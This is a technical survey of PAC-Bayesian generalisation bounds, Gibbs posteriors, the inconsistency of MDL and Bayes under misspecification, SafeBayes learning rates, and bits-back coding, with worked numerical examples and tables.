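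In the first and last rows, the user must fix β before seeing the data, although the best β depends on the data. Another union bound lets the user choose β afterwards from a fixed grid. Alquier describes a grid of powers of e between 1 and n, which has only seven values when n is 1,000. Allowing for all seven replaces ln 1/δ with ln 7/δ, which adds 2.8 bits, as many as a code would need to state the chosen β.

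### A guarantee for a random draw

All four bounds limit r(ρ), the error rate when a fresh model is drawn from ρ for every new prediction. They apply to random draws because the proof controls only averages over ρ. With continuous parameters, ρ must also be spread out, because a single point has an infinite divergence from the prior.

Catoni and Alquier both prove a variant for users who draw one model from ρ and keep it. It replaces KL(ρ‖π) with ln(ρ(h)/π(h)), where h is the drawn model. The probability of 1 − δ then covers both the sample and the draw, and the guarantee holds for one rule for choosing ρ, fixed in advance, rather than for all posteriors at once.

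Another option is to average the predictions. If the loss is convex, as squared error is, the averaged prediction has a risk of at most r(ρ). For 0–1 error, a majority vote weighted by ρ is wrong only when classifiers with at least half of the weight are wrong, so its risk is at most 2r(ρ). In 2003 McAllester listed as an open problem a proof that the vote does better than a random draw, as one would expect. He cared about averaging for practical reasons. Language models for speech recognition at the time combined predictions based on the previous two words, the previous word and no previous words. This mixture predicted much better than the single, smaller structure that MDL selected.

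### The best posterior

For a fixed β, the part of the first bound that depends on ρ is r̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/β. The posterior that minimises it is the *Gibbs posterior*,

ρ_β(h) = π(h) e^(−βr̂(h)) / E_π[e^(−βr̂)].

The proof reuses the change of measure, this time with f = −βr̂:

βr̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) = KL(ρ‖ρ_β) − ln E_π[e^(−βr̂)].

Only the first term on the right depends on ρ, and it is zero when ρ = ρ_β. Catoni's bound increases with the same sum, so ρ_β minimises it too.

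The name comes from statistical mechanics, where a Gibbs distribution describes a system of particles at a given temperature. The loss corresponds to energy and β to inverse temperature. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as β grows the posterior concentrates on the models with the fewest mistakes. Suppose the four models from the first section, a, b, c and d, have prior weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and err on 20%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the sample. With β = 10, model a still has the largest weight, 31%, and c and d have 21% each. With β = 50, c and d have 46% each and a has 1%.

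The best β follows from balancing the terms β/8n and (KL + ln 1/δ)/β. They are equal when

β = √(8n(KL(ρ‖π) + ln 1/δ)),

and the bound then has the familiar margin √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln 1/δ)/2n). Multiplying the first bound by n turns the average loss into a number of mistakes, and the divergence then has a factor of n/β. This is the penalty weight λ, the number of mistakes that each nat of divergence must save. Since the best β grows as √n, so does λ. McAllester found the same order for his own bound, which a Gibbs posterior also minimises when the list of models is finite.

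If the models make few mistakes, λ is smaller. Catoni's nearly optimal β for the last bound is √(2n(KL + ln 1/δ)/(r̂(1 − r̂))), where r̂ is short for r̂(ρ). This β increases as r̂ approaches zero. At r̂ = 0, his bound becomes 1 − exp(−(KL + ln 1/δ)/n) in the limit of large β, so each extra nat of divergence raises the bound on the risk by about 1/n, whatever the sample size. The √n in the exchange rate therefore comes from noise in the labels or from models that cannot fit them.

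McAllester also proved that a much simpler posterior does nearly as well. It restricts the prior to models whose empirical risk falls in a narrow band and weights them as the prior does. Its bound is approximately

ℓ + √(ln(1/p(ℓ))/2n),

where p(ℓ) is the prior density of models with empirical risk ℓ, and the user picks the ℓ that gives the smallest total. The penalty thus depends on how common good models are under the prior. No individual model has to have a short name.

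### Choosing among classes

To compare classes, the user gives class M_j a weight w_j and its own prior π_j over the models in it. The overall prior is

π = Σ_j w_j π_j.

A posterior that lies entirely in M_j has a penalty of

KL(ρ‖π) = KL(ρ‖π_j) + ln 1/w_j

if the classes do not overlap. If they do, as nested polynomials do, the penalty can only be smaller, so the sum on the right is still safe to use. With the Gibbs posterior in each class and one β for all of them, selection means choosing the class with the smallest value of

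−ln w_j − ln E_{π_j}[e^(−βr̂)].

The first term is the class weight that MDL also uses. The second term averages e^(−βr̂) over the whole class, much as the Bayesian mixture averages the probability of the data.

Alquier works out the penalty for a class with k parameters and a bell-shaped prior, normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every direction. For a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation s,

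KL(ρ‖π_j) = ‖m‖²/2σ² + (k/2)(s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1).

With s = σ/√n, the second term is (k/2)(ln n − 1 + 1/n). It grows as (k/2) ln n, the same code length that Rissanen found for stating k parameters, and for the same reason, which is that the posterior occupies a share of the prior of order 1/√n in each direction. For three parameters and 1,000 observations, this term is 12.8 bits, compared with 14.9 for MDL's (k/2) log₂ n.

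The two methods use this count differently. Without the mean term and the class weights, the third bound in its square-root form gives a margin of 0.089 for three parameters and 0.135 for ten, at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The ten-parameter class must therefore average about 46 fewer mistakes under its posterior to match the three-parameter class's bound.

A width of 1/√n suits a loss that rises in proportion to the distance from the best parameters. If the loss is smooth at its minimum, with curvature J, small shifts in the parameters increase it less, so a larger width is better. Minimising the first bound then gives s² = 1/(βJ). With β of order √n, the width shrinks only as n^(−1/4), and the penalty grows as (k/4) ln n.

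The penalty can be independent of the number of parameters. If s = σ = 1, the divergence is ‖m‖²/2 for any k. Langford applies this to linear classifiers by moving the posterior a distance μ from the origin, in the direction of the learned weights, which makes the divergence μ²/2 nats. At a distance of 5, it is 12.5 nats, or 18 bits, whether there are ten dimensions or a million. Random draws from such a wide posterior may classify the sample badly. This happens less often when the points lie far from the boundary between the labels, so a wide margin can compensate for a large number of parameters.

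### How close the chosen class comes to the best

An *oracle inequality* compares the selected class with the choice of someone who knew all the true risks. To get one, apply the first bound to the selected posterior ρ̂, and then run the same proof with r and r̂ exchanged, which limits how far the empirical risk can exceed the risk. Allowing each bound to fail with probability δ/2 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

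r(ρ̂) ≤ min_j min_ρ { r(ρ) + β/4n + 2(KL(ρ‖π_j) + ln 1/w_j + ln 2/δ)/β },

where the inner minimum runs over distributions in class M_j. The selected class therefore does almost as well as the best trade-off in any class between true risk and penalty. A poor class on the list does no harm beyond using up some of the prior weight.

This resembles Barron and Cover's index of resolvability, except that the penalty is divided by β instead of n. With β of order √n, the excess over the best risk shrinks roughly as 1/√n. For 1,024 equally weighted models and 1,000 observations, Alquier's bound on the excess, averaged over samples, is 0.059. He adds that a faster rate is impossible in the worst case, but further assumptions often allow one.

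Catoni reports that some statisticians thought PAC-Bayesian theory offered nothing beyond union bounds, because a user can round the parameters as Rissanen did, give each rounded value a prior weight, and apply the countable bound with no change of measure. He describes such a prior for real numbers, which encodes the sign, the order of magnitude, the number of binary digits and then the digits themselves. Under this prior, 0.75 has a code length of 7.8 bits.

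Catoni's answer was a technique called *localisation*. The prior must not depend on the sample, but it may depend on the unknown source. He therefore uses a prior proportional to π(h)e^(−βr(h)), which gives more weight to models with low true risk, and then bounds the divergence from this prior using quantities that the user can compute. The method can remove ln n terms from the rates, which he thought union bounds alone could hardly do. However, the refined bounds have worse constants, and he advised people whose samples are small relative to the number of parameters to try the simplest bounds first.

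### Two classifiers, two verdicts

Suppose classifier A takes 10 bits to describe and errs on 12% of the sample, while B takes 100 bits and errs on 8%. One way to choose between them is to pick the one that gives the shorter two-part code for the labels. The length of this code is the bits for the classifier plus nH(r̂), where H is the binary entropy from the noisy intervals experiment. Another way is to pick the one with the smaller countable bound at δ = 0.05.

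| | Code length, bits | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A, n = 1,000 | 539 | 0.190 |
| B, n = 1,000 | 502 | 0.270 |
| A, n = 10,000 | 5,304 | 0.142 |
| B, n = 10,000 | 4,122 | 0.140 |

The code switches from A to B at about 710 observations and the bound at about 9,000, so with 1,000 observations the code selects B and the bound selects A, while with 10,000 both select B. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the sharper kl form lowers the bound's switching point to about 3,600. With 1,000 observations the bound still selects A, with limits of 0.171 for A and 0.222 for B.

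The difference comes from the penalty weight, λ. The code uses λ = 1, and each mistake avoided between error rates of 12% and 8% shortens the code by 3.2 bits. The bound counts mistakes directly and uses a λ of order √n. Dividing by B's 90 extra bits shows the effect.

| Mistakes per extra bit | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by B | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| Required by the code | 0.31 | 0.31 |
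| Required by the bound | 1.33 | 4.2 |

When the sample is ten times larger, B's advantage over A, counted in mistakes, is also ten times larger, but the advantage it needs to match A's limit is only √10 times larger. At n = 1,000, B would need to make about 120 fewer mistakes than A. A makes only 120, so B could make almost none.

A's smaller upper limit does not prove that A has the lower risk. B may well be better, and the KL version could reveal this if B has many near-equivalents. Suppose that 2^90 of the classifiers with 100-bit names each err on 8% of the sample. A posterior spread evenly over them has a divergence of 10 bits, and the square-root form of the third bound limits the posterior's risk to 0.164, which is below A's limit.

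When such extra information is missing, the caution is justified. Langford proved that for any prior weights, sample size and number of mistakes, some learning problem makes the countable bound, computed with the exact binomial distribution, fail almost as often as δ permits. In his construction, the classifiers' mistakes are independent of one another.

A version of it with B's figures shows how the code can go wrong. Suppose there are 2^99 classifiers with 100-bit names, each with a true risk of 21%. On a sample of 1,000, the one with the fewest mistakes will almost certainly make 80 or fewer. The two-part code would select it over A, although its risk is still 21% and A's is probably below 17%. In this problem, a majority vote of all the classifiers would almost never be wrong, but the code can use only one classifier at a time, and none of them alone describes how the labels arise.

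## When every model is wrong: how heavily to weigh the prior, 2004 to 2026

In the last example, the two-part code chose a classifier with a risk of 21% over a better one, because one of 2^99 equally bad classifiers happened to fit the sample well. More data would have corrected the choice, since eventually no bad classifier in a finite list still fits well by chance, but an infinite list may always contain one that does. In 2004, Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* constructed a problem in which MDL keeps choosing a worse classifier however much data arrive.

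### The good classifier that never wins

Each label in their problem is a fair coin toss. Each input is an infinite sequence of binary features x_0, x_1, x_2, …, and classifier c_j predicts that the label equals x_j. Suppose x_0 matches the label 80% of the time, so c_0 has a risk of 0.2. The other features all match the label on "easy" examples and are independent fair coin tosses on "hard" ones. If 70% of the examples are hard, c_1, c_2, … each have a risk of 0.35.

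A sample of 100,000 examples contains about 70,000 hard ones. Any particular bad classifier gets them all right with probability 2^(−70,000), but among the first 2^(70,000) or so, one probably does. Stating that classifier's position in the list takes about 70,000 bits, and there are no mistakes left to encode. With c_0, the sender has to state which 20% of the labels are wrong, which takes H(0.2) = 0.722 bits per label, or 72,200 bits. The shorter message therefore uses a classifier with a risk of 0.35. Both lengths grow in proportion to n, so more data widens the gap.

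Here L* is the risk of the good classifier, not a code length. The argument works whenever the bad classifiers' risk is below H(L*)/2. The gap between the two risks can be largest at L* = 0.2, where the bad classifiers' risk can come arbitrarily close to 0.361.

The prior has to fall slowly along the list, as Rissanen's code for whole numbers does. If the weights fall as 1/j² instead, identifying the lucky classifier takes twice as many bits, and the limit drops to H(L*)/4. That still exceeds L* when L* is below about 0.16. A steeper prior makes the failure smaller and rarer, but no fixed power of j removes it.

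In a longer version with the same title, Grünwald and Langford (2007) rule out a badly chosen prior as the explanation. They draw the learning problem at random, so that each classifier's chance of being the best one equals its prior probability. MDL's risk still ends up at least 0.05 higher than that of another rule that uses the same prior. This other rule minimises the countable bound from the last section, with δ = 1/n, and its risk approaches the lowest risk of any classifier on the list, for any prior and any source.

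Bayesian averaging can fail too. Applying Bayes' rule requires turning each classifier into a probability distribution, usually by assuming that it errs at a fixed rate whatever the input. All three Bayesians whom Grünwald and Langford asked chose this method. For L* = 0.2, Grünwald and Langford proved that a vote weighted by the posterior can keep an error rate close to 0.259, and they suspected that the true limit was again 0.361.

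### Why the proof of consistency does not apply

Consistency theorems for MDL and Bayes assume that the source is among the candidates. Here the source is not among them, because no single classifier with evenly spread errors describes how the labels depend on all the features together. The misfit can be slight. In *Safe learning*, Grünwald (2010) gives the good model a prior weight of, for example, one half and a small divergence from the source. In another version of the problem, c_0 is the best of all possible classifiers, and the only false assumption is that its errors are equally common on easy and hard examples.

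A simpler data source shows which step of the proof fails. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, drop the distinction between easy and hard examples, so each feature matches the label independently of the others. Let x_0 match the label with probability 0.9 and every other feature match it with probability 0.75.

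A lucky classifier, one that makes no mistakes on the sample, saves 0.469n bits compared with c_0, since H(0.1) = 0.469. The chance of such a saving is 0.75^n, or 2^(−0.415n), so a lucky classifier takes only about 0.415n bits to name. With 10,000 examples, a typical message takes about 4,170 bits with the lucky classifier and 4,690 with c_0. If c_0 with independent errors were the true source, the no-hypercompression inequality would limit the chance of such a saving to 2^(−0.469n), and naming a lucky classifier would typically take at least as many bits as it saved.

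The inequality relies on the average of q/p being at most one, where p is the distribution that generates the data and q is a competitor. If p is instead the best available model, the average can exceed one. For example, p might be the model that gives c_0 an error rate of 10%, and q a competitor that gives c_1's prediction a probability of one. The average of 1/p is 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2, and q gives the actual label a probability of one on 75% of examples and zero on the rest. The average of q/p is therefore 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 for each example, and 1.5^n for a sample of n examples.

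### The worst error for each penalty weight

A natural response is to make each bit of prior cost count for more. Zhu and Srebro study the rule that selects the classifier h with the smallest value of

λ log₂(1/π(h)) + log₂ C(n, n·r̂(h)),

among those that err on at most half the sample. The second term is the number of bits needed to state which labels h gets wrong, and is approximately nH(r̂(h)). Standard MDL has λ = 1.

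They worked out how high the risk can remain as n grows, over all sources and all priors that give the good classifier at least some fixed weight. For λ ≤ 1, the answer is

1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ).

At λ = 1 this is 1 − 2^(−H(L*)), which is about 0.28 for L* = 0.10 and 0.39 for L* = 0.20.

The example above gives half of the proof. If the bad classifiers have risk q, naming one that makes no mistakes on the sample takes about n log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits. The rule selects it over c_0 if λ log₂(1/(1 − q)) is less than H(L*), that is, if q is below the stated limit. Grünwald and Langford's construction, which used easy and hard examples, gave a risk of only 0.23 for L* = 0.10, because classifiers with a given risk are less likely to make no mistakes on the sample there.

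To prove that the risk cannot be higher, Zhu and Srebro use a PAC-Bayesian bound. With high probability, every classifier on the list satisfies

kl(r̂(h), r(h)) ≤ (log₂(1/π(h)) + a term of order log n)/n,

with kl measured in bits. Multiply both sides by λ and add H(r̂(h)). Apart from the log n term, the right side is now the quantity that the rule minimises, divided by n. For the selected classifier it is no larger than for the good one, so

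λ kl(r̂, r) + H(r̂) ≤ H(L*) + terms that vanish as n grows.

This must hold whatever the selected classifier's empirical risk r̂ is, so they take the r̂ that minimises the left side. For λ ≤ 1 that is r̂ = 0, and the left side becomes λ log₂(1/(1 − r)). Solving for r gives the limit.

For λ above one, the most dangerous classifier makes fewer mistakes on the sample than its risk would suggest, but still makes some. The limiting risk q is then the solution between L* and ½ of

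q^(λ/(λ−1)) + (1 − q)^(λ/(λ−1)) = 2^(−H(L*)/(λ−1)).

| Penalty weight λ | Worst limiting risk, L* = 0.10 | Worst limiting risk, L* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

For any fixed λ of at least one, the limiting risk is below ½ whenever L* is, so the rule eventually does better than guessing. Zhu and Srebro call this "tempered" overfitting. It can still be severe when there is little noise. With λ = 1 and L* = 0.01, the risk can stay at 0.054, more than five times L*, and this ratio has no upper limit as L* approaches zero.

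When λ is below 1, the rule is sure to beat guessing only if H(L*) is less than λ. For λ = 0.5, L* must be below 0.11. If λ shrinks to zero as the sample grows, the limiting risk can be any number below one, so the chosen classifier may be wrong almost every time.

No fixed λ is large enough for every source. When L* is 0.10 and the bad classifiers have a risk of 0.25, a λ of 1.13 is enough for the good classifier to win in the long run. If the bad classifiers have a risk of 0.15, it takes a λ of 2.5, and if they have a risk of 0.11, it takes about 10. The user does not know these risks, so a rule that works for all sources needs a λ that keeps growing.

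It must also grow more slowly than n/log n. If b is the code length of the good classifier, the average risk then exceeds L* by at most a constant times

[1/λ + λ(b + log n)/n + √(log³ n / n)] / (1 − 2L*).

The first term is the excess from too small a penalty, and the second is the excess from too large a one. They are equal when λ = √(n/(b + log n)). For a 10-bit classifier, this is about 21 with 10,000 examples and 183 with a million. The user doesn't need to know b, because any λ proportional to √n shrinks the excess at a rate of about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. PAC-Bayesian bounds with noisy labels led to a penalty weight of the same order.

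A λ of order n can be too large. Suppose a good classifier has a prior weight of 0.1 and a bad one has a weight of 0.9. The good one's name is 3.2 bits longer, and no classifier can save more than n bits on n labels. At λ = 10n, the rule therefore chooses the bad classifier whatever the data, and that classifier's risk may be anything below ½. Zhu and Srebro could not determine what happens when λ is between n/log n and 10n.

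### Continuous priors

These results cover lists of classifiers, each with its own positive weight. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, extend them to continuous priors. Their rule chooses the posterior ρ that minimises

nH(r̂(ρ)) + λ KL(ρ‖π),

and they measure its risk by drawing a new classifier from ρ for each prediction. The worst limiting risk is the same function of λ and L* as before, and the same growth rates of λ make the rule consistent. Spreading the posterior over many classifiers therefore gives no protection in the worst case, at least for random draws.

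The minimising posterior is a Gibbs posterior. At λ = 1, it is also the result of estimating the labels' noise rate from the data and then applying Bayes' rule as if that rate were known. Any other λ corresponds to adding a prior on the noise rate that depends on the sample size n. For λ above one, this prior favours noise rates near ½, more strongly as n grows, which counteracts the tendency to explain noisy labels with a complex classifier. A prior on the noise rate that does not change with n has the same limiting effect as λ = 1.

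Zhu and colleagues also show that a full Bayesian posterior, which averages over the noise rate instead of estimating it, can do at least as badly in the limit. They do not know whether it can do worse, or whether the growing λ makes it consistent.

### Too many points on the line

Data sets with infinitely many independent features are unusual. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same failure in ordinary linear regression. The outcome was 0.1 times the sum of four input variables, plus noise. Up to 50 or 100 variables were available, and class M_p used the first p of them. Each class had standard priors on the coefficients and the noise variance, and the prior over classes favoured small p.

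In one version of the experiment, the models were correct, and the noise had a variance of 1/40 everywhere. In the other, a fair coin was tossed for each observation. On heads, all the inputs and the outcome were exactly zero. On tails, the observation was generated as in the first version, but with a noise variance of 1/20. The average variance was therefore the same in both versions, and so was the best model, which had four variables and a variance of 1/40. In the second version, the models were wrong only in assuming that the noise is equally strong everywhere. The data had no outliers, and half of the points lay exactly on the true regression surface.

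Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) reported the same experiments at greater length and averaged the results over 30 runs. When the models were correct, Bayesian selection and averaging did very well with both 50 and 100 variables. With the exact zeros, both methods favoured classes with far too many variables, predicted badly and underestimated their own squared error. They eventually recovered, but much later with 100 variables than with 50. This suggests that they would never recover with infinitely many variables, though an experiment cannot prove it. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had serious problems.

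With fewer than 100 observations, the posterior average of the models had a lower total log loss than the best single model, which helps to explain the failure. Each model in the classes has the same variance at all inputs, but the variance of an average of models can change with the input. When the inputs are all zero, the models' predictions are close together and give the observed zero a high probability density. Elsewhere their predictions differ, so the average is spread out, which suits the noisy points. The average thus imitates the uneven noise, even though the individual models in it predict poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because the average encodes the data in fewer bits than the best model in the classes should allow.

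They also moved the easy points away from zero and added a little noise to them, and the effect persisted but was smaller. They report that in 2016 De Heide found several real data sets on which a repaired method did substantially better than standard Bayes. The problem is therefore more than a curiosity, but these examples do not show how common it is.

### Choosing the learning rate from the data

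The repair, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power η before combining it with the prior. A learning rate η of ½ corresponds to a penalty weight λ of 2. Let p be the best available model. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that there is often a critical value of η below which the average of (q/p)^η is at most one for every model q, and the consistency proofs then hold again. In the example with risks of 0.10 and 0.25, the critical value is ½. With η set to ½, the average for the competitor whose average ratio was 1.5 falls to 0.95, and no other model on the list has an average above one.

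The critical value depends on the unknown source, so SafeBayes estimates a suitable η from the data. It tries a grid of values, which in the experiments ran from 1 down to 1/256. For each η, it goes through the sample in order. At each step, it forms a posterior from the observations so far, computes each model's log loss on the next observation, and averages these losses over the posterior. It then selects the η with the smallest sum of these averages.

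Averaging the individual losses gives a low total only when most of the posterior weight lies on models that predict well by themselves, because errors that cancel in the mixture still count. A Bayesian would instead average the models' probabilities first and then take the logarithm, which gives the prequential code of a mixture. Choosing η by the length of that code favours values close to one, because this criterion rewards hypercompression.

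In a polynomial version of the experiment, with 100 observations, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and avoided most of the overfitting. In the main experiment, including the exact zeros roughly doubled the number of observations it needed to reach the same accuracy. That is about as good as could be expected, since half of the observations carried little information. When the models were correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

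Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes finds the best model, provided the ratio between any two models' probabilities has a fixed upper limit, a condition that normal distributions do not meet. The proof also covers only predictions from the average of all the posteriors formed along the way, not from the final posterior that a user would normally report. Grünwald and van Ommen suspected that neither restriction was necessary.

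### Is a short description enough?

Rissanen sought a good explanation of the data, not a "true" model, so the fact that every candidate is false is no objection to MDL. The lucky classifier gives the shorter message, but it describes new data badly. In the example with risks of 0.10 and 0.25, encoding each new label takes 0.47 bits with the good classifier and 0.81 with the lucky one, even after the lucky one's estimated error rate is corrected. Grünwald and Langford confirm that a similar failure occurs under log loss, the loss MDL is designed to minimise.

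Rissanen's position is stronger for codes that mix the whole list. The total log loss of a Bayesian mixture exceeds nH(L*) by at most a small amount, whether or not any model is true. Each time the mixture predicts the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most ½ and so loses at least one bit, which limits its share of mistakes to about H(L*). This limit is weak (0.47 for L* = 0.10), but the mixture's log loss is nearly as good as the best model's. A code that predicts well as a whole can still do badly when it is used to select one classifier or is judged by a different loss.

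If the labels are the output of one classifier with independent random errors, λ = 1 is sound in the long run. The noisy intervals experiment met this condition, and MDL recovered there at moderate noise rates. But Zhu and Srebro show that for any n, however large, some prior and correctly specified source keep the risk noticeably above L*. They bound the limit of this worst case by 2L*(1 − L*), which is 0.18 for L* = 0.10, compared with 0.28 when the models are wrong.

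Another way to avoid false models is to enlarge the class until it contains the source. Grünwald and Langford object that users seldom know how the noise depends on the inputs, and that learning this from scratch may take far more data. A further option is to add every mixture of the existing models, so that no average can beat the best member. They show with three classifiers that this can increase the error rate. On each example, one classifier chosen at random is right, and the other two both give the result of the same coin toss, so each classifier is wrong a third of the time. The mixture with the lowest log loss weights them equally and takes 0.79 bits per label, compared with 0.92 for a single classifier. But it predicts whichever label the majority gives, so it is wrong half the time.

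The worst cases also depend on an unfavourable prior. They require infinitely many classifiers whose mistakes are nearly independent and whose codewords are as short as the Kraft inequality allows. The problem cannot arise in the limit if there is a fixed number of points beyond which the classifiers can no longer produce every possible labelling. A more suitable code may also help. Grünwald and Langford cite Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues, who replied to the noisy intervals experiment by attributing MDL's poor results to a code that stated the boundaries too precisely. MDL apparently did well with a code that took the precision of the boundaries into account.

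For some priors, even λ = 0 is tolerable. In 2023, Manoj and Srebro studied the rule that picks the shortest computer program reproducing every label in the sample. Under an arbitrary prior, the risk of such a rule can approach one. With program length as the prior, the risk stays below 1 − 2^(−H(L*)), the worst-case limit for standard MDL. A program can always reproduce the labels by combining the good classifier with a list of its mistakes, which takes about nH(L*) bits. The shortest program is at most that long, so fewer candidates can fit the sample by chance than under an arbitrary prior.

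### The price of a heavier penalty

When the models are nearly right, lowering η means that more data is needed to reach the same accuracy. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, it slows convergence by a factor of about 1/η, so an η of 0.4 can mean two and a half times the error at a given sample size.

A λ that grows as √n can delay the choice of a better classifier much longer. Suppose one classifier takes 100 bits to describe and predicts every label correctly, while the alternative is a constant guess that takes almost no bits to describe and is wrong half the time. With the constant guess, encoding the labels takes n bits. Standard MDL switches to the correct classifier after about 100 examples. With λ = √n, it switches only when 100√n is less than n, which takes 10,000 examples.

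A user who knows the labels are clean can therefore keep λ near one. The kl form of the countable bound makes the adjustment automatically. In this example, with δ = 0.05, it selects the correct classifier after fewer than 100 examples.

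## Bringing the two penalties under one formula, 1993 to 2019

A two-part code penalises a model by the length of its codeword. A PAC-Bayesian bound penalises a posterior by KL(ρ‖π), which can be far smaller when many models fit about equally well. In an earlier example, 2^90 classifiers each had a 100-bit codeword, but a posterior spread evenly over them had a divergence of 10 bits. Four years before the first PAC-Bayesian bound, two neural network researchers showed that this divergence is also a code length.

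### Getting the random bits back

A neural network computes its output with adjustable numbers called weights, and it may have more weights than training examples. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp wanted to penalise the weights by their code length. Stating every weight to the same high precision wastes bits, because a network often works nearly as well when some weights are only roughly right. Hinton and van Camp therefore had the sender draw the weights at random from a posterior ρ, with a wide spread for any weight whose exact value matters little.

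The four models from the first section show how many bits a random draw requires. Models a, b, c and d have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. Sender and receiver both know the inputs, the code and the learning algorithm, but only the sender knows the labels. On these data, the algorithm produces a posterior split evenly between c and d. The sender also has to transmit an unrelated file whose bits look random.

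1. She takes the next bit of the second file and uses it to choose a model, c for 0 and d for 1. Suppose the bit is 1.
2. She sends d's codeword, which takes three bits.
3. She sends the labels, encoded with the help of d.
4. The receiver decodes the labels, runs the learning algorithm on the complete data and obtains the same posterior. He sees that the sender chose d and not c, so the next bit of the second file must be 1.

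The sender uses three bits to name the model, but those bits also carry one bit of the other file. The model therefore adds a net two bits to the message, which is KL(ρ‖π) for this posterior.

The same subtraction works for continuous parameters. If the sender draws θ from ρ and rounds it to a grid with spacing s, encoding the rounded value takes −log s − log π(θ) bits. Drawing it uses −log s − log ρ(θ) random bits, which the receiver recovers. The −log s terms cancel, and the average difference is KL(ρ‖π).

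For the coin that landed heads 550 times in 1,000 tosses, with a uniform prior, stating a θ drawn from the ordinary Bayesian posterior to six decimal places takes 19.9 bits, of which the receiver recovers 16.0 on average. With twelve decimal places, it takes 39.9 bits and the receiver recovers 35.9. The net length is 3.9 bits at either precision. Encoding the tosses with the drawn coin takes 993.5 bits on average, 0.7 more than with the best coin. The total is 997.4 bits, exactly the length of the uniform mixture's code. Recovering bits in this way therefore removes the waste in an ordinary two-part code, which has several possible messages for the same data.

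If the sender has no second file, she saves nothing in practice, but the net code length is still a valid measure of how much she has learned about the parameters from the data. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with introducing the scheme in 1990. They use it to interpret variational Bayesian learning, which replaces an intractable posterior with a simpler one, as a search for a short code.

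Hinton and van Camp tested the method by training a network with 521 weights to predict the effectiveness of peptides, which are small molecules, from 128 numbers describing each one. The network learned from 105 examples. On 420 new molecules, its squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the mean, compared with 0.317 using the usual penalty on the sum of the squared weights and 0.967 using no penalty.

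They had to start with a penalty weight λ of 0.05 and raise it to 1 in steps to get this result. When they applied the full penalty from the start, the network soon ignored its inputs and predicted the mean. That useless network had the shortest total description they found, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of encoding the weights. The network that predicted well was only a local minimum of the description length, so its success is weak evidence for choosing the shortest description.

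The encoding may be partly to blame. Their posterior gave every weight independent noise, and they noted that this overstates the information in the weights when the noise is in fact correlated. They also fitted the prior, a mixture of five normal distributions, to the data and did not count the bits needed to state it.

### Any code for labels gives an error bound

Bits-back coding turns the PAC-Bayesian penalty into a code length. In *PAC-MDL Bounds*, Blum and Langford (2003) instead derived bounds from code lengths. They imagined a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the inputs, and related several standard bounds on error to the number of bits the sender needs to send the labels.

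Banerjee and Langford (2004), in *An Objective Evaluation Criterion for Clustering*, state the theorem exactly. Pool n training inputs with u test inputs, and fix a prefix code whose messages each assign a label to every input in the pool. The receiver must be able to decode a message without knowing which inputs are for training. Suppose a message of L bits gives the wrong label to m training inputs and m′ test inputs. Write T(m, m′) for the probability that, if m + m′ mistakes fell at random among the n + u inputs, at least m′ of them would land in the test part. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every message satisfies

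T(m, m′) ≥ δ · 2^(−L).

The user knows m and L, so the largest m′ that satisfies the inequality is an upper limit on the number of test mistakes.

The proof divides up the failure probability, as McAllester's countable bound does. For a fixed pool, the total number of mistakes for each message is fixed. The observations are independent draws from one source, so every split of the pool into training and test parts is equally likely. For each message, the chance of a split so uneven that T falls below δ · 2^(−L) is less than δ · 2^(−L). By the Kraft inequality, these chances add up to at most δ over all messages.

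Classifier A from the earlier comparison has a 10-bit name and makes 120 mistakes on 1,000 training examples. With 1,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits it to 183 test mistakes. An eleventh bit would have to remove two or three training mistakes to leave this limit unchanged. In a two-part code for the labels, it would only have to remove about a third of a mistake to keep the total code length the same.

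*PAC-MDL Bounds* lists the VC-dimension and PAC-Bayesian bounds as special cases. *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, a list of Langford's papers, adds sample-compression and Occam's razor bounds. The countable bound is an Occam's razor bound. The examples below show how each kind of bound can arise from a message about a pool of 2,000 inputs.

| Kind of bound | Content of the message | Example | Bits |
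|---|---|---|---|
| Occam's razor | The name of a classifier on a fixed list | Prior weight 1/1,024 | 10 |
| VC dimension | The number of the labelling, among all those the class can produce | A threshold on a line, 2,001 labellings | 11 |
| Sample compression | The few examples that determine the classifier, with their labels | Five examples out of 2,000 | 53 |
| PAC-Bayes | A region U of parameters that all label the pool alike | π(U) = 1/1,024 | 10 |

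The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The class of thresholds has VC dimension one. There are infinitely many thresholds, but they produce only 2,001 different labellings of 2,000 points, so the receiver needs only the index of the labelling. Identifying a labelling from a class with VC dimension d takes at most about d log₂(e(n + u)/d) bits, so this penalty also grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

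In the last row, the prior is continuous. Parameter values that give the whole pool the same labels are interchangeable, and together they can have positive weight, so the message only has to identify the region they form. If a posterior covers several regions, the expected message length for a random draw is the average of the regions' name lengths. The bits-back protocol reduces this to the divergence of the posterior from the prior.

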